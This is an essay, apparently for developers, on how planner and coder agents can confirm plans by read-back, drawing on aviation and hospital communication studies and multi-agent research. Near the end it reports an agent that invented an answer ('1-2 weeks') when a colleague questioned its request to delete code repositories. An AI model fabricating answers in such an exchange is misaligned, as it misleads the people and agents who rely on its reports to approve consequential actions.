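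Repetition can help models too, though for a different reason. In a test described by Kutomanov, requirements accumulated over a conversation of up to 20 turns, and repeating them all at the end raised the share of requirements that models fulfilled by 22.3 percentage points. The models had trouble finding requirements scattered across the conversation, so a planner that has changed its mind several times should send one complete, current plan rather than a series of amendments.

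Aviation's preference for brevity needs the most care when applied to plans. Radio messages are kept short because extra words take up airtime and memory, but shortening a plan can remove a condition the coder needs. *What Should Agents Say?* (2026) compared five ways of passing work between agents and found that short messages sometimes omitted information the next agent needed. Forwarding everything, including the explanations, cost more and rarely gave the best results. A planner can therefore leave out most of its reasoning, but it should keep every condition.

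### Rewriting a line of the plan

The signs question shows what these rules look like in practice. Besides omitting the rule for zero, the planner's line, "calculate the product of signs and sum of all numbers", is ambiguous. For the list 3, −2, a coder could reasonably return −1 by adding the numbers themselves, −5 by adding their magnitudes, or two separate results. A clearer version would be:

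*Plan version 3, for the coder*

1. Add up the absolute values of all the numbers. Call this the total.
2. Give each number a sign: 1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative, 0 if it is zero. Multiply all the signs together.
3. Return the total multiplied by the result of step 2.
4. If the list is empty, return None and skip steps 1 to 3.
5. Examples: 3, −2 gives −5, and 3, 0, 2 gives 0.

This version is several times as long as the original, but each line covers one thing that the coder can repeat and the planner can confirm or correct. It defines "sign" and gives values for the edge cases instead of a vague instruction such as "handle zeros appropriately". Names of functions, files and parameters need the same precision, copied character for character even when they look misspelled.

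The examples are especially useful because a program can check them without interpreting prose. In one study that Kutomanov reviews, models received ten instructions at once. The success rate was 65.7% when a language model was the judge and 21.3% when a program checked the same requirements.

Even when the planner writes this way, it can miss an edge case. If it overlooks the empty list, line 4 will be missing, however carefully it words the rest. Some developers try to prevent such gaps by using a structured format with named fields for the planner to fill in. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), for instance, compares free text with a format that gives every requirement its own identifier, so that a checker can identify which requirement a result violates. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends structured handovers because software can check whether they are complete.

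The evidence for structured messages is mixed. In Kostromin and colleagues' test, free text gave a higher average success rate than fixed message types for seven of the eleven models and a lower one for the other four. With free text, Qwen3.8-27B rose from 55% to 96% on the chain, while Gemma4-31B fell from 89% to 77% on a ring. With three runs per setting, the smaller differences could be noise, but fixed message types clearly don't help every model.

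Structure solves some mechanical problems. One developer quoted in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had an agent that occasionally sent malformed messages to the others. Software can detect such messages if the format is fixed. It can also detect an empty field, but not a useless entry such as "handle appropriately" in a field for edge cases.

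*Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) suggests that the planner's first draft deserves most of the attention. A chain of agents passed information along, each seeing only the previous message. With a strong model, at least 97.3% of the information survived six handovers. In every format except free text, most of the small loss occurred when the first agent formatted the information, and later agents copied what they received, including its gaps.

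## Having the coder read the plan back

A coder can still misunderstand a well-written plan, and the planner will notice only if the coder has to show its interpretation. The coder can do this in several ways, from just replying "understood" to writing the full program and having another agent describe it. The duplicates problem is a good test of these methods because the error is easy to miss. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the user wants 1, 3, 4, but the coder is about to write a program that returns 1, 2, 3, 4.

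### Six replies to the same instruction

| Form of reply | What the planner receives | Does it show the misreading? |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | "Roger" | No |
| Verbatim repetition | "Remove all duplicates in the input list" | No |
| Paraphrase | "Keep the first copy of each value and drop the later ones" | Yes, if it replaces the ambiguous word |
| Worked example | 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 gives 1, 2, 3, 4 | Yes, if the input contains a repeated value |
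| Test written before the code | A check that the program returns 1, 2, 3, 4 for that list | Yes, if the planner reads the test |
| Description of the finished code | "Returns each distinct value once, in order of first appearance" | Yes, if the describer works from the code alone |

"Roger" shows only that something arrived, or which plan arrived if the coder adds the version number.

Having the coder repeat the plan word for word catches a little more, such as a skipped line or a function name that the coder has "corrected". Software can compare the two texts character by character, so the planner doesn't have to judge whether they match. The comparison would still pass an ambiguous instruction such as "remove all duplicates", because the coder can repeat it exactly and still misunderstand it.

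A paraphrase forces the coder to choose its own words, which can reveal how it read the plan. But a paraphrase like "Return the list with its duplicates removed" hides the error as well as the original did. A developer can reduce this risk by telling the coder to avoid the plan's key terms, or by asking what happens to each copy of a repeated value. Paraphrase also suits rules that a few examples can't cover, such as "never change a customer's record without logging it."

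A worked example leaves less room for vagueness, but the input has to be one on which the two readings differ. For the list 1, 2, 3, both give the same answer. The list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 separates them, but the numbers that should remain are already in ascending order, so a program that deleted the right values and then sorted the rest would look correct. The list 4, 2, 3, 2, 1 exposes both the misreading and the sorting, since the right answer is 4, 3, 1. It is therefore better for the planner to choose the inputs and work out its own answers first, and for the coder to supply only the outputs. A coder that picks its own examples may well pick ordinary ones that give the same answer under every reading.

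Lyu and colleagues quote a shortened version of the requirement. The full HumanEval problem is to remove all elements that occur more than once, and it includes this same list as an example, with the expected output. Passing the example along would probably have prevented the misreading, and a planner that still has the example in its context can at least recognise a wrong read-back.

A test is a worked example that software can run on the program later. If the coder understands the plan but makes a slip, the test can catch it. If the coder misunderstands the plan and nobody else reads the test, a pass is misleading because the test and the program contain the same mistake. For example, a coder who wrongly expects 1, 2, 3, 4 writes a program that returns 1, 2, 3, 4, and the test passes.

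A description of the finished code can expose both misreadings of the plan and coding mistakes, because it reports what the program does. The agent writing the description should not see the plan, or it may describe what the program was meant to do instead. Comments and function names can also reveal the intent. If a function is called "remove_duplicates" and a comment repeats the phrase, the agent may simply write "removes duplicates", so it makes sense to remove comments and replace descriptive names first.

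The table runs roughly from weak to strong. A prose description comes only after the coder has done the work, and it can miss an edge case that a single test would expose. For a small function, a few well-chosen examples before coding seem the best starting point, with a paraphrase of any rule the examples don't cover. None of this helps if the planner overlooks a wrong answer or shares the coder's misreading, a particular risk when both run on the same model.

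### Replies that sounded right

On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a foggy runway in Tenerife, and 583 people died. The controller had given the KLM crew the route to fly after take-off, but not permission to take off. The first officer read the route back and added, "We are now at take-off." The controller took this to mean that the aircraft was waiting in position, but the captain had begun to roll. The controller answered "OK" and told the KLM crew to stand by. The Pan Am crew, still on the runway, transmitted at the same moment, and the interference covered much of what followed the "OK".

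The misunderstanding in that exchange came from the added remark and the "OK", not from the route. Both were ambiguous, and each fitted what its listener already believed. Aviation authorities later reserved the word "take-off" for giving or cancelling take-off clearance, and controllers and crews now say "departure" in other contexts.

A more recent accident involved a reply that was clear but revealed too little. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The tower had told the helicopter crew about a jet "circling" for runway 33, meaning it would leave its initial approach path to land there. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's final account (NTSB, 2026), the crew didn't hear the word "circling" because of poor radio reception. The instructor pilot replied that they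 had the traffic in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye, and the controller agreed.

The pilot could have given the same reply whether or not the word had come through. The reply also didn't identify which aircraft the crew was looking at, and the jet was one of five airplanes approaching from the south in the dark. Repeating the whole message would have exposed the missing word. It is much less certain that this would have prevented the collision, because the crew did hear the runway number, which gave them some of the same information.

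About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet. Within weeks, AP's *Helicopter crew in collision with plane may not have heard key instruction* (2025) reported that the crew might have missed this instruction too. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* lists blocked transmissions among the causes of risk.

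A program may cut or summarise a long plan to fit the coder's context, much as static can remove words from a radio call. A coder that received only part of the plan can still answer "understood". Even a verbatim read-back would help here, because the planner or a simple text comparison would find the gap.

H. Clayton Foushee and Karen Manos describe two less serious cases in a chapter of Billings and Cheaney's *Information Transfer Problems in the Aviation System* (1981). In one, a captain climbing out of Atlanta asked, "075, the heading, right?" and understood the first officer to answer, "Yeah, OK." The captain wanted to confirm the heading the controller had assigned. The first officer thought the captain was asking whether 075 was a good direction to fly, and it seemed good. The controller soon ordered an immediate turn.

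In the other case, a controller assigned a flight leaving LaGuardia a heading of 340. The first officer read back 340 and set it on his own instrument. The captain, who was flying, and the second officer had both heard 240. The captain turned to 240, and the first officer said nothing. The read-back didn't reveal the captain's mistake because the first officer gave it.

Developers can accidentally have one model call produce the read-back and another, with a fresh context, write the code. The second call may then interpret the plan differently, so its context should include the approved read-back.

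### What studies of people measured

Foushee and Manos also analysed the 12 complete cockpit recordings from Ruffell Smith's simulator study, in which 18 crews flew a Boeing 747. They sorted 5,216 remarks into ten categories, and 11% were acknowledgements of a command, question or observation. Crews that acknowledged more made fewer errors. The correlation was −0.68 with total errors, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, and −0.61 with errors in operating the aircraft's systems.

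With only 12 crews, the correlation of −0.68 is imprecise, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.17 to −0.90. The researchers also compared many kinds of remark with several kinds of error, which makes it easier to find a strong correlation by chance. Foushee and Manos noted that they couldn't tell whether a lack of agreement caused errors or resulted from them. The same doubt applies to acknowledgements, because crew members in trouble may have less time to answer one another.

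The study's definition of an acknowledgement matters even more for a planner and a coder. An acknowledgement did not have to repeat anything, so a reply like the "Yeah, OK" over Atlanta would presumably have counted. Foushee and Manos thought acknowledgements helped partly by encouraging crew members to keep speaking up, an effect with no obvious counterpart in software. The correlation is better evidence that attentiveness helps crews than that read-back does.

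Full read-backs have become more common on aviation radio. *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2006) covers 12,148 controller messages recorded at five busy approach control facilities in 2003 and 2004. Pilots fully repeated 82.7% of them, up from 60% in a 1996 study by Cardosi and colleagues. Another 4.0% received only an acknowledgement such as "roger", and 3.8% received no acknowledgement. Both studies covered Dallas–Fort Worth, Los Angeles and New York, but the other facilities differed and the later study included only busy periods, so part of the rise may come from the choice of recordings. The comparison also doesn't show whether the extra read-backs prevented errors.

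About 6% of the read-backs contained at least one error under the study's strict scoring, or 1.3% under a more lenient one. The errors were concentrated in the conditions attached to instructions. Pilots made an error in 1.2% of read-backs of a plain altitude and in 18.6% of those of an altitude restriction, which applies at or until a particular point. Speeds showed a similar pattern. One controller told a pilot to hold a speed as far as a named point, and the pilot read back only, "I'll keep one eighty speed." The difference is partly due to the strict scoring, because a restriction has more words to omit. But coders drop conditions too, so a planner checking a read-back might look first for every "until", "unless" and "only if".

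Hospitals have borrowed the procedure, usually under the name closed-loop communication. StatPearls (2026), a medical reference work, describes simulated obstetric emergencies in which teams that communicated this way gave a patient magnesium sooner. It also concludes that the method has little empirical evidence behind it in healthcare, and warns that too many call-outs with no clear recipient cause confusion.

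In *Closed-Loop Communication Improves Task Completion in Pediatric Trauma Resuscitation*, El-Shafy and colleagues (2018) reviewed 387 spoken orders in recordings of injured children's treatment. Teams completed closed-loop orders 3.6 times sooner than the others. The study wasn't randomized, though, so staff may simply have been more likely to confirm an order they were about to carry out. It also measured speed, so it doesn't show whether read-back would keep a coder from carrying out the wrong plan.

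Barenfanger and colleagues (2004), in *Improving Patient Safety by Repeating (Read-Back) Telephone Reports of Critical Information*, counted the errors that read-back caught. Laboratory staff telephoned test results and asked the person at the other end to repeat them, which exposed 29 errors in 822 calls (3.5%). This is the most direct evidence for read-back itself among these studies, but agents don't mishear, and the study mainly concerns details that people get wrong over the telephone, such as names and results.

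### How pilots confirm a written clearance

Agents' messages are more like the text clearances that some cockpits now receive than spoken ones. With controller-pilot data link, a clearance appears on a cockpit display, and the pilot selects a reply such as WILCO ("will comply") or UNABLE. This reply takes the place of a read-back.

*Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) explains why this is reasonable. Accents and fast speech can't garble a text message, and data link removes the errors people make when repeating numbers they hear, although a controller can still send the wrong clearance.

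WILCO works largely because the messages it answers come from a short list with fixed meanings. A trained pilot can read "DESCEND TO AND MAINTAIN" followed by a flight level in only one way. A plan can contain any sentence, including one like "remove all duplicates" that has two meanings. If the coder could answer only WILCO, its reply would be like "roger", confirming that it had received the plan without showing how it understood it.

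Pilots also needed more than the button. In *Flight Crew Cooperation during live Controller-Pilot Datalink Communication trials*, Goteman and Dekker report on ten ordinary airline flights that one of them observed over 11 months. When a clearance comes by radio, both pilots normally hear it. One reads it back and the other repeats the important parts, so there are several chances to notice a mistake. With data link, the pilot who opens the message may be the only one who knows its contents.

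On eight of the ten flights, the pilot handling the messages read them aloud before replying, although the airline had not told crews to do this. The other pilot nodded, answered or set the new altitude before the first pilot sent WILCO. Crews did this more as they gained experience. When they were busy, some pilots replied without telling their colleague. On one flight, a clearance arrived while the commander was talking to the cabin crew, and the copilot accepted it alone. The commander checked what had happened as soon as the conversation ended.

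The study used a convenience sample of ten flights at one airline and did not count how many errors the reading aloud prevented. It does suggest that when the message itself is reliable, it is useful to check what the receiver is about to do with it before they accept it. The pilots did this with their clearances, and a coder can do the same by stating its expected outputs before it reports that it has accepted the plan.

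In Lennertz, Sparko and colleagues' *NextGen Flight Deck Data Comm* (2015), 16 flight crews in a simulator spent less time looking down at their displays when a synthetic voice read each message aloud. That helps pilots, who have to watch several instruments, but an agent doesn't have to look away from anything to read a plan.

Another feature of data link probably transfers better. In some aircraft, the pilot can load a clearance into the flight systems by pressing a button instead of retyping the numbers. A planner-coder team can likewise pass the planner's examples straight to the program that runs the tests, so the coder can't miscopy them or replace them with examples that suit its own reading of the plan.

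A second confirmation did not always help. The rules at the time required pilots to confirm each data link clearance by voice as well. Twice, this interfered with the crew's own coordination and left them unsure who was doing what.

### Restatements, tests and round trips

Researchers have tested several methods in which a model restates a task or commits to a test before anyone relies on its answer. Most were designed for a single model or for a model and its user, so their results are only indirect evidence about a planner and a coder.

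The simplest form of read-back is to have a model reword a question before answering it. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Rephrase and Respond* that this raised accuracy on a range of tasks. Nobody checked the rewording, so the method lacks the hearback needed for a closed loop. Rewording could help a model that had overlooked something, but a model that confidently misread the question could restate its misreading.

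Lyu and colleagues' repair for planner-coder teams combined rewording the question with an extra agent that explained the plan. Each team divided its attempts between the original question and two rewordings. PairCoder, whose plans were already fairly readable, gained more from the rewordings than from the explanations, while MetaGPT, whose plans were more abstract, gained more from the explanations. A team that tries several wordings gets several chances to interpret the question correctly, but it still needs a way to recognise which program is correct.

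TiCoder gets that information by asking the user about tests. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) describe it in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*. A model generates several candidate programs and several possible tests. The user sees a test, which amounts to a question such as "Should 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 give 1, 2, 3, 4?", and answers yes or no. The system discards the programs that conflict with the answer and asks about another test if necessary.

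The candidate programs also help to choose the question. If some return 1, 3, 4 for this list and others return 1, 2, 3, 4, the list separates them. Asking about the list 1, 2, 3 would waste the user's time because the programs would all return the same output. A planner-coder team could use the same method, with the coder writing several quick drafts, a program searching for inputs on which their outputs differ, and the planner supplying the correct outputs. The method fails when all the drafts contain the same misreading, because the search then finds no differences.

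In a study with 15 programmers, those who used TiCoder were significantly more likely to judge correctly whether the generated code was right. In a larger test with four models and two sets of Python problems, the share of problems solved at the first attempt rose by an average of about 46 percentage points within five questions. However, the test replaced the user with an idealised stand-in that always answered correctly, and a planner with an ambiguous requirement won't always do that. The models are also old by now.

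Round-trip methods start from the finished code. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024) had a model describe a piece of code and then write new code from the description. If the new code behaves like the old, the description has captured what the code does. They developed this to score models without human-written answers, and the scores agreed well with established benchmarks.

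As a read-back, a round trip of this kind has a serious gap, because it never compares anything with the plan. Suppose the coder misreads the plan and writes a program that keeps one copy of each value. A second program written from an accurate description of the first will also keep one copy, so the two programs will match. To expose the misreading, the planner has to compare the description with what it meant. The second program shows only that the description is good enough to be worth comparing.

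Clover, by Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023), includes the intention in the check. It takes a program, a plain-language description and a formal specification, which states precisely what the program must do in a form that a proof tool can verify. The system regenerates some of these from others and accepts the set only if they all agree. On 60 small textbook-style programs, it accepted up to 87% of the correct sets and none of the deliberately faulty ones.

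Clover is stricter than a comparison of two pieces of prose because its formal specification has to state which values remain after "remove all duplicates." But the description still has to be clear. If it contains only that ambiguous phrase, a model may write a specification that requires keeping one copy, which then agrees with a program that does the same. Textbook programs also have short, tidy descriptions, unlike many real plans.

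### Attempts at read-back between agents

No published trial seems to have compared the programs that the same planner and coder produce with and without a read-back. The closest recent experiment is in *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (Teymoorianfard, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026), which used teams of simulated robots. Each robot saw only part of a scene, and the team had to decide whether a task was safe. The researchers compared free discussion with HUDDLE, a fixed procedure that draws partly on crew resource management.

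HUDDLE has the robots ask about missing information, share what they know and assess it before they vote. Before moving or inspecting something, a robot announces the action and its purpose. Its teammates can review the announcement, and the robot then confirms, revises or withdraws the action. This is similar to a coder announcing what it is about to write and waiting for comments.

The full procedure's largest gain in accuracy was 42 percentage points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a simulated bedroom. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon were already nearly perfect on the household tasks, but they gained 8 and 17 points in a harder hospital setting. The announcements were only one part of the procedure, and the published comparisons don't isolate their effect, a problem that evaluations of airline training also have.

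Restating a fact doesn't guarantee that it will be used. In the hospital, the weaker models shared far more of the necessary information under HUDDLE, but the proportion of failed runs in which robots ignored something a teammate had shared rose from 28% to 55%. Teymoorianfard and colleagues explain that more information reached the discussion, including some misleading notes and conflicting records. A coder might similarly repeat a condition correctly and then leave it out of the program, so it is worth running the examples from the read-back again once the code exists.

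Developers can at least make sure that the coder waits for an acknowledgement. In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) built a software copilot that follows fixed rules and doesn't use a language model. When it detects a faulty position sensor, it tells the human pilot and waits for the pilot to agree or disagree, a practice the researchers took from crew resource management. They proved mathematically, for their model of the team, that the active sensor does not change if the pilot disagrees.

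A planner-coder team can have the same kind of safeguard without a proof if the program that runs the agents blocks the coder from editing files until the planner has confirmed the read-back. This guarantees that confirmation comes before editing, but not that the planner read the reply carefully. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also assumed in the copilot's model that the pilot always responds, and left late or missing answers for future work. Software agents time out and crash, so the team also needs a rule for what happens when no confirmation arrives.

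## Checking the read-back, correcting it and asking questions

A read-back can prevent an error only if the sender notices when it is wrong. On 19 February 1989, a controller at Kuala Lumpur told the crew of Flying Tiger flight 66, a Boeing 747 freighter, to "descend two four zero zero", meaning 2,400 feet. The captain took "two" for "to" and answered, "Okay, four zero zero." A careful listener could have caught the error, but the controller didn't correct it. The crew descended towards 400 feet, did not act on the ground-proximity alarm, and hit a hillside. All four people on board died.

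### How often controllers miss a wrong read-back

In the tape studies that Cardosi and colleagues summarise, controllers corrected 66% of wrong read-backs on average. The share was 89% for controllers handling aircraft between airports, 63% for those in charge of the runways, 60% for those handling approaches and departures, and 50% for those directing aircraft on the ground. In *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition*, Chen, Kopald and colleagues (2017) put the uncorrected share at 40% for control towers, which is about right for approach control too but much too high for traffic between airports. All these shares come from small numbers of errors. The tapes of traffic between airports contained only 27, so 89% probably means that controllers missed three.

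Chen and colleagues also cite a later study of approach control in which controllers left 92% of the errors uncorrected. Differences in how studies count errors may explain much of that, because controllers let many harmless discrepancies pass. In 150 exchanges between pilots and ground controllers at New York's Kennedy airport, controllers asked for a correction in only three. They accepted replies that changed the order of the items or left out "left" and "right", perhaps because the airport's layout made the turn obvious.

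Even a real error that nobody corrects rarely has serious consequences. Chen and colleagues estimate one runway incursion, in which an aircraft enters a runway without permission, for every 163,000 missed errors. Some pilots misspeak but then do the right thing, and controllers can still see where the aircraft goes. A coder that has misread its plan will usually write the wrong program, so the planner can't assume that a missed error will be harmless.

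*Human Factors in Aviation Operations* (Monan, 1988) examined 417 incidents reported by pilots and controllers, and counted 298 cases in which a controller failed to catch a wrong or missing reply. In 148 of the incidents, aircraft came too close to each other. Monan selected reports of failed exchanges, so the numbers don't show how often controllers miss errors in ordinary traffic. Pilots relied on the check and repeatedly took a controller's silence as approval: "No challenge from controller, so we climbed." One pilot suspected that most controllers wouldn't question a read-back even if it were a social security number.

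At the time, airlines required pilots to read instructions back, but Monan found no written rule that required controllers to listen. (The American controllers' handbook now tells them to make sure read-backs are correct.) A developer can easily make the same omission by telling the coder to restate the plan without telling the planner what to do with the restatement. Silence between agents is also ambiguous, because a planner that has timed out looks the same as one with no objection. In *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications*, Hildebrandt (2026) warns that a group of agents may treat "a missing voice as agreement".

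Cardosi and colleagues analysed 386 reports containing 407 communication errors. In 47% of the errors, the pilot read back the wrong thing and the controller didn't catch it. In another 25%, the pilot gave no read-back at all. In one of these cases, a crew asked to fly directly to a point and the controller answered "unable", which one of the pilots heard as "when able". The first officer replied with only the flight number, so the controller couldn't spot the misunderstanding. In a further 18%, the controller made the mistake, the pilot repeated it accurately, and the controller didn't notice. These are shares of reported errors and may not match the shares in everyday communication.

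Controllers miss many read-back errors because they expect a correct reply. More than 99% of their messages on the tapes led to no read-back error, so they are often already planning the next call when the pilot answers. Catching one error can also distract them from another. During a busy training session, a controller told a pilot to climb to 10,000 feet and to turn after passing 3,000. The pilot read back 13,000 and 2,000. The controllers caught the wrong turning altitude but missed the wrong climb altitude.

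A planner can overlook one wrong condition in a long, otherwise correct paraphrase, even though it doesn't have other aircraft to track as a controller does. It therefore makes sense to have the planner judge each line of the read-back separately instead of asking it whether the whole thing looks correct.

### When the sender made the mistake

Cardosi and colleagues call the last kind of failure a "hearback error type II", and 73 of the errors they studied were of this kind. In three examples, pilots correctly repeated instructions that controllers had misspoken. One controller gave a heading of 200 degrees instead of 050, another said right instead of left, and a third cleared a pilot to descend to 24,000 feet, "thinking all the time I had said" 28,000.

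The same thing can happen with the signs question, in which the user wants the sign of zero to count as 0. Suppose the planner mistakenly writes "give zero a sign of 1". The coder reads back that the list 3, 0, 2 gives 5, and the planner approves this because it matches the plan, although the user wanted the result to be 0. A better paraphrase or a more careful coder wouldn't have helped, because the coder understood the plan correctly and the mistake was in the plan itself.

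Cardosi and colleagues advise controllers to check each read-back against the flight strip, the written record of what they intend for that aircraft. This check works only if the record is right. One controller in the reports gave an aircraft an altitude meant for another flight and also entered the wrong altitude in the computer. A planner's notes can be wrong in the same way, so the planner should check the read-back against the user's original requirement as well as the plan.

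The order of the checks matters too. If the planner first works out from the requirement what 3, 0, 2 should give, it gets 0 and can see that the coder's 5 is wrong, then look at the plan to find out why. If the plan also gives 5, the planner made the mistake and has to issue a new version. If the plan gives 0, the coder misread it. If the requirement allows both answers, as "remove all duplicates" does, only the user can settle the question.

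### How many misreadings get through

A simple calculation shows how the losses add up. Suppose a team reads back a share *f* of the plans that its coder has misread. A share *s* of those misreadings shows in the read-back, and the checker catches and corrects a share *c* of the ones that show. The share of misreadings that survive is then

1 − *f* × *s* × *c*.

If *f* = 0.9, *s* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.7, then out of 100 misread plans, the coder reads back 90, the misreading shows in 54 of those read-backs, and the checker catches about 38. The other 62 become programs. The values for *f*, *s* and *c* are illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured all three for a planner-coder team.

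| Change to the team | *f* | *s* | *c* | Misreadings that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 62% |
| Read back every plan | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 58% |
| Use a better checker | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 49% |
| Use a more revealing form of read-back | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 43% |

In this example, a nearly perfect checker still lets half the misreadings through, because many of them never appear in the read-back. A team whose coder already gives well-chosen examples would gain more from improving the check.

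*f* can be lower than it looks because it depends on the share of misread plans that the coder reads back, which may be smaller than the share of all plans it reads back. For example, a developer might save time by skipping the read-back for plans that seem simple, but "remove all duplicates" seems simple and can still be misread.

The formula also covers only misreadings by the coder. It leaves out the planner's own mistakes and the harm from false alarms, in which the checker "corrects" a coder that had understood the plan.

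### Choosing the checker

The planner is the natural choice to check the read-back because it wrote the plan and may still have its reasoning in context. But it is also the agent most likely to approve a mistake in that plan.

An ordinary program can do part of the checking more reliably. If the planner has recorded that the input 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 should give 1, 3, 4 and the coder expects the output 1, 2, 3, 4, a program can report the difference every time. It can also compare version numbers, file names and parameter names. It can't decide whether "drop later copies" means the same as "delete every value that occurs more than once".

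Another language model can compare an instruction with its read-back when both are in prose, and this approach has been tested in air traffic control. *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a transcribed instruction and the pilot's reply and labels the reply as correct, incorrect, incomplete, non-standard or not a read-back. A small trained classifier suggests a label. A language model, Qwen3-14B, receives that suggestion and similar past exchanges. It identifies the purpose of each message and the values it contains, such as the altitude or runway, before choosing the final label.

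| Method | Replies labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Hand-written matching rules | 26% |
| Language model with written instructions only | 43% |
| Trained classifier only | 87% |
| Full system | 91% |

The rules did badly because pilots shorten and rearrange what they repeat. The language model also did badly when it had only a description of the task, so asking a second model "Is this read-back correct?" may not help much. In the full system, the language model helped most with incorrect read-backs, raising accuracy on them from 72% to 91%. Many of these had a single wrong number, which the classifier tended to miss. Qwen3-14B is a small model by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger one might need less help.

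The test was also easier than real traffic in some ways. Deng and colleagues made most of the faulty read-backs by altering real, correct ones, and these altered replies made up nearly half of the test. On the radio, under 1% of messages lead to a read-back error, so false alarms matter much more. An earlier prototype by Chen and colleagues raised false alarms on 18 of 199 correct read-backs of one instruction, or 9%. If 1% of read-backs were wrong, that rate would produce about nine false alarms for every real error. The prototype's mistakes came from speech recognition, which agents don't need, but for agents too, the share of objections that are false alarms will rise as the coder gets better at understanding its plans.

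A more basic limit is that the system sees only the instruction and the reply, so it can't detect the error if the controller gives the wrong altitude and the pilot repeats it. Deng and colleagues report that the system also produced a proper correction for 488 of 505 faulty replies, but it builds corrections by rearranging the controller's own words, so they would repeat any mistake in the instruction. They intend to add flight plans and radar data. For a checker between planner and coder, the equivalent of that data is the user's requirement, which a developer can supply from the start.

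A reasonable split is for a program to compare all exact values and for the planner to judge the rest against the requirement. Adding another model makes most sense if it has different information from the planner or tends to make different mistakes.

### Correcting a misreading and ending the exchange

Repeating an instruction does not always correct a wrong read-back. In one of the Kennedy airport exchanges, the controller told a pilot to cross runway "three one left" and then listen on another radio frequency. The pilot read back "one three left". The controller repeated the whole instruction, and the pilot made the same mistake. The controller then left out the frequency and said twice that it was runway three one left, and the pilot got it right.

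A planner can likewise correct only the item that was wrong and contrast the two readings: "Delete every copy of a repeated value, including the first. [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] gives [1, 3, 4], not [1, 2, 3, 4]." Because the coder could simply copy that answer, the next read-back should use a new input, such as [5, 5, 6]. A coder that has understood the correction will answer [6], and one that still keeps first copies will answer [5, 6].

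The exchange should end when the planner explicitly confirms a particular version of the plan. If the planner changes the plan during the exchange, the changed lines need their own read-back. The exchange also needs a limit, because two agents can keep answering each other indefinitely. Hildebrandt calls this an "echo loop" and recommends a fixed budget of turns and a "pass" message for an agent that has nothing to add. Hildebrandt's paper argues for these measures in nuclear power plant control rooms but does not test them.

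For a small coding task, two failed corrections of the same line seem a sensible limit. By then the wording is probably at fault, so the planner should rewrite the step or ask the user. The program that runs the agents should count the turns, since the agents may lose track. If they reach the limit without a confirmation, the program should stop the task and not treat the last read-back as approved.

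### Letting the coder ask or object

Read-back assumes that the coder has one interpretation of the plan, but sometimes it has two, or can see that the plan won't work. Pilots have standard phrases for such situations. They say "say again" to ask the controller to repeat a message, and "unable" when they can't comply.

Pilots don't always ask when they are unsure what a controller said. Monan describes a crew that had asked for 10,000 feet and couldn't make out the reply. The copilot thought it was 15,000, the captain read back 14,000, and the copilot didn't argue because the flight was short and they would soon be asking to descend. The controller had given them 10,000, and they climbed into someone else's airspace. In other incidents, crews effectively voted on what the controller had said. Cardosi and colleagues advise pilots to ask, and never to read back a guess in the hope that the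 controller will correct it.

"Say again" is of little use to a coder, which would receive the same text a second time. A better question sets out the alternatives, such as "Should 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 give 1, 3, 4 or 1, 2, 3, 4?" This shows the planner where the ambiguity lies and can be answered in a few words. "Unable" is more useful, because a coder needs it when the plan calls a function that doesn't exist or when two steps contradict each other. Without that option, the coder will probably improvise a way to finish.

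CRM courses also teach pilots to raise a concern in stages instead of stopping at hints, as the crew of United 173 did. In one scheme, Robert Besco's PACE, the junior pilot first probes with a question, then alerts the captain to the problem, then challenges the plan, and finally gives an emergency warning. A coder could start by asking how the plan treats zero. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, it could point out that the plan gives 5 for the input 3, 0, 2 where the requirement gives 0, and then propose a change. As a last resort, it could refuse to continue and pass the disagreement to the user. The stages help only if someone has to respond to an objection. The program running the agents can enforce this by blocking edits until the planner has answered.

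Trials with coding agents suggest that asking questions helps when information is missing. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues removed details from descriptions of real software problems and let the agents question a simulated user who had the full version. Asking questions raised performance by up to 74% compared with working from the incomplete description alone. But the agents had trouble telling complete descriptions from incomplete ones, and they seldom asked unless their instructions encouraged it. The simulated user also had the missing details, which a planner may not have.

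*AgentAsk* (2025) applies the idea to handovers between agents. A small trained model checks each message before it reaches the next agent and decides whether to ask for clarification, what to ask and whom. This improved accuracy on mathematics, reasoning and coding problems with modest overhead. Because a separate component decides when to ask, the receiving agent doesn't have to detect its own misunderstanding, which is hard when the wrong reading seems obviously right.

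A needless question from the coder delays the work and may lead the planner to change a correct decision. *ClarifyGPT* (2023) reduces this risk in much the same way as TiCoder chooses its tests. A model first writes several programs, then asks a question only if they behave differently on the same inputs.

An agent can also make up its answer to a question. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a colleague for permission to delete some code repositories. When the colleague asked something that the agent's instructions didn't cover, the agent made up the answer "1-2 weeks". A planner might do the same when the coder asks about a case the user never mentioned. The planner needs permission to say that it doesn't know, and a way to reach the user.

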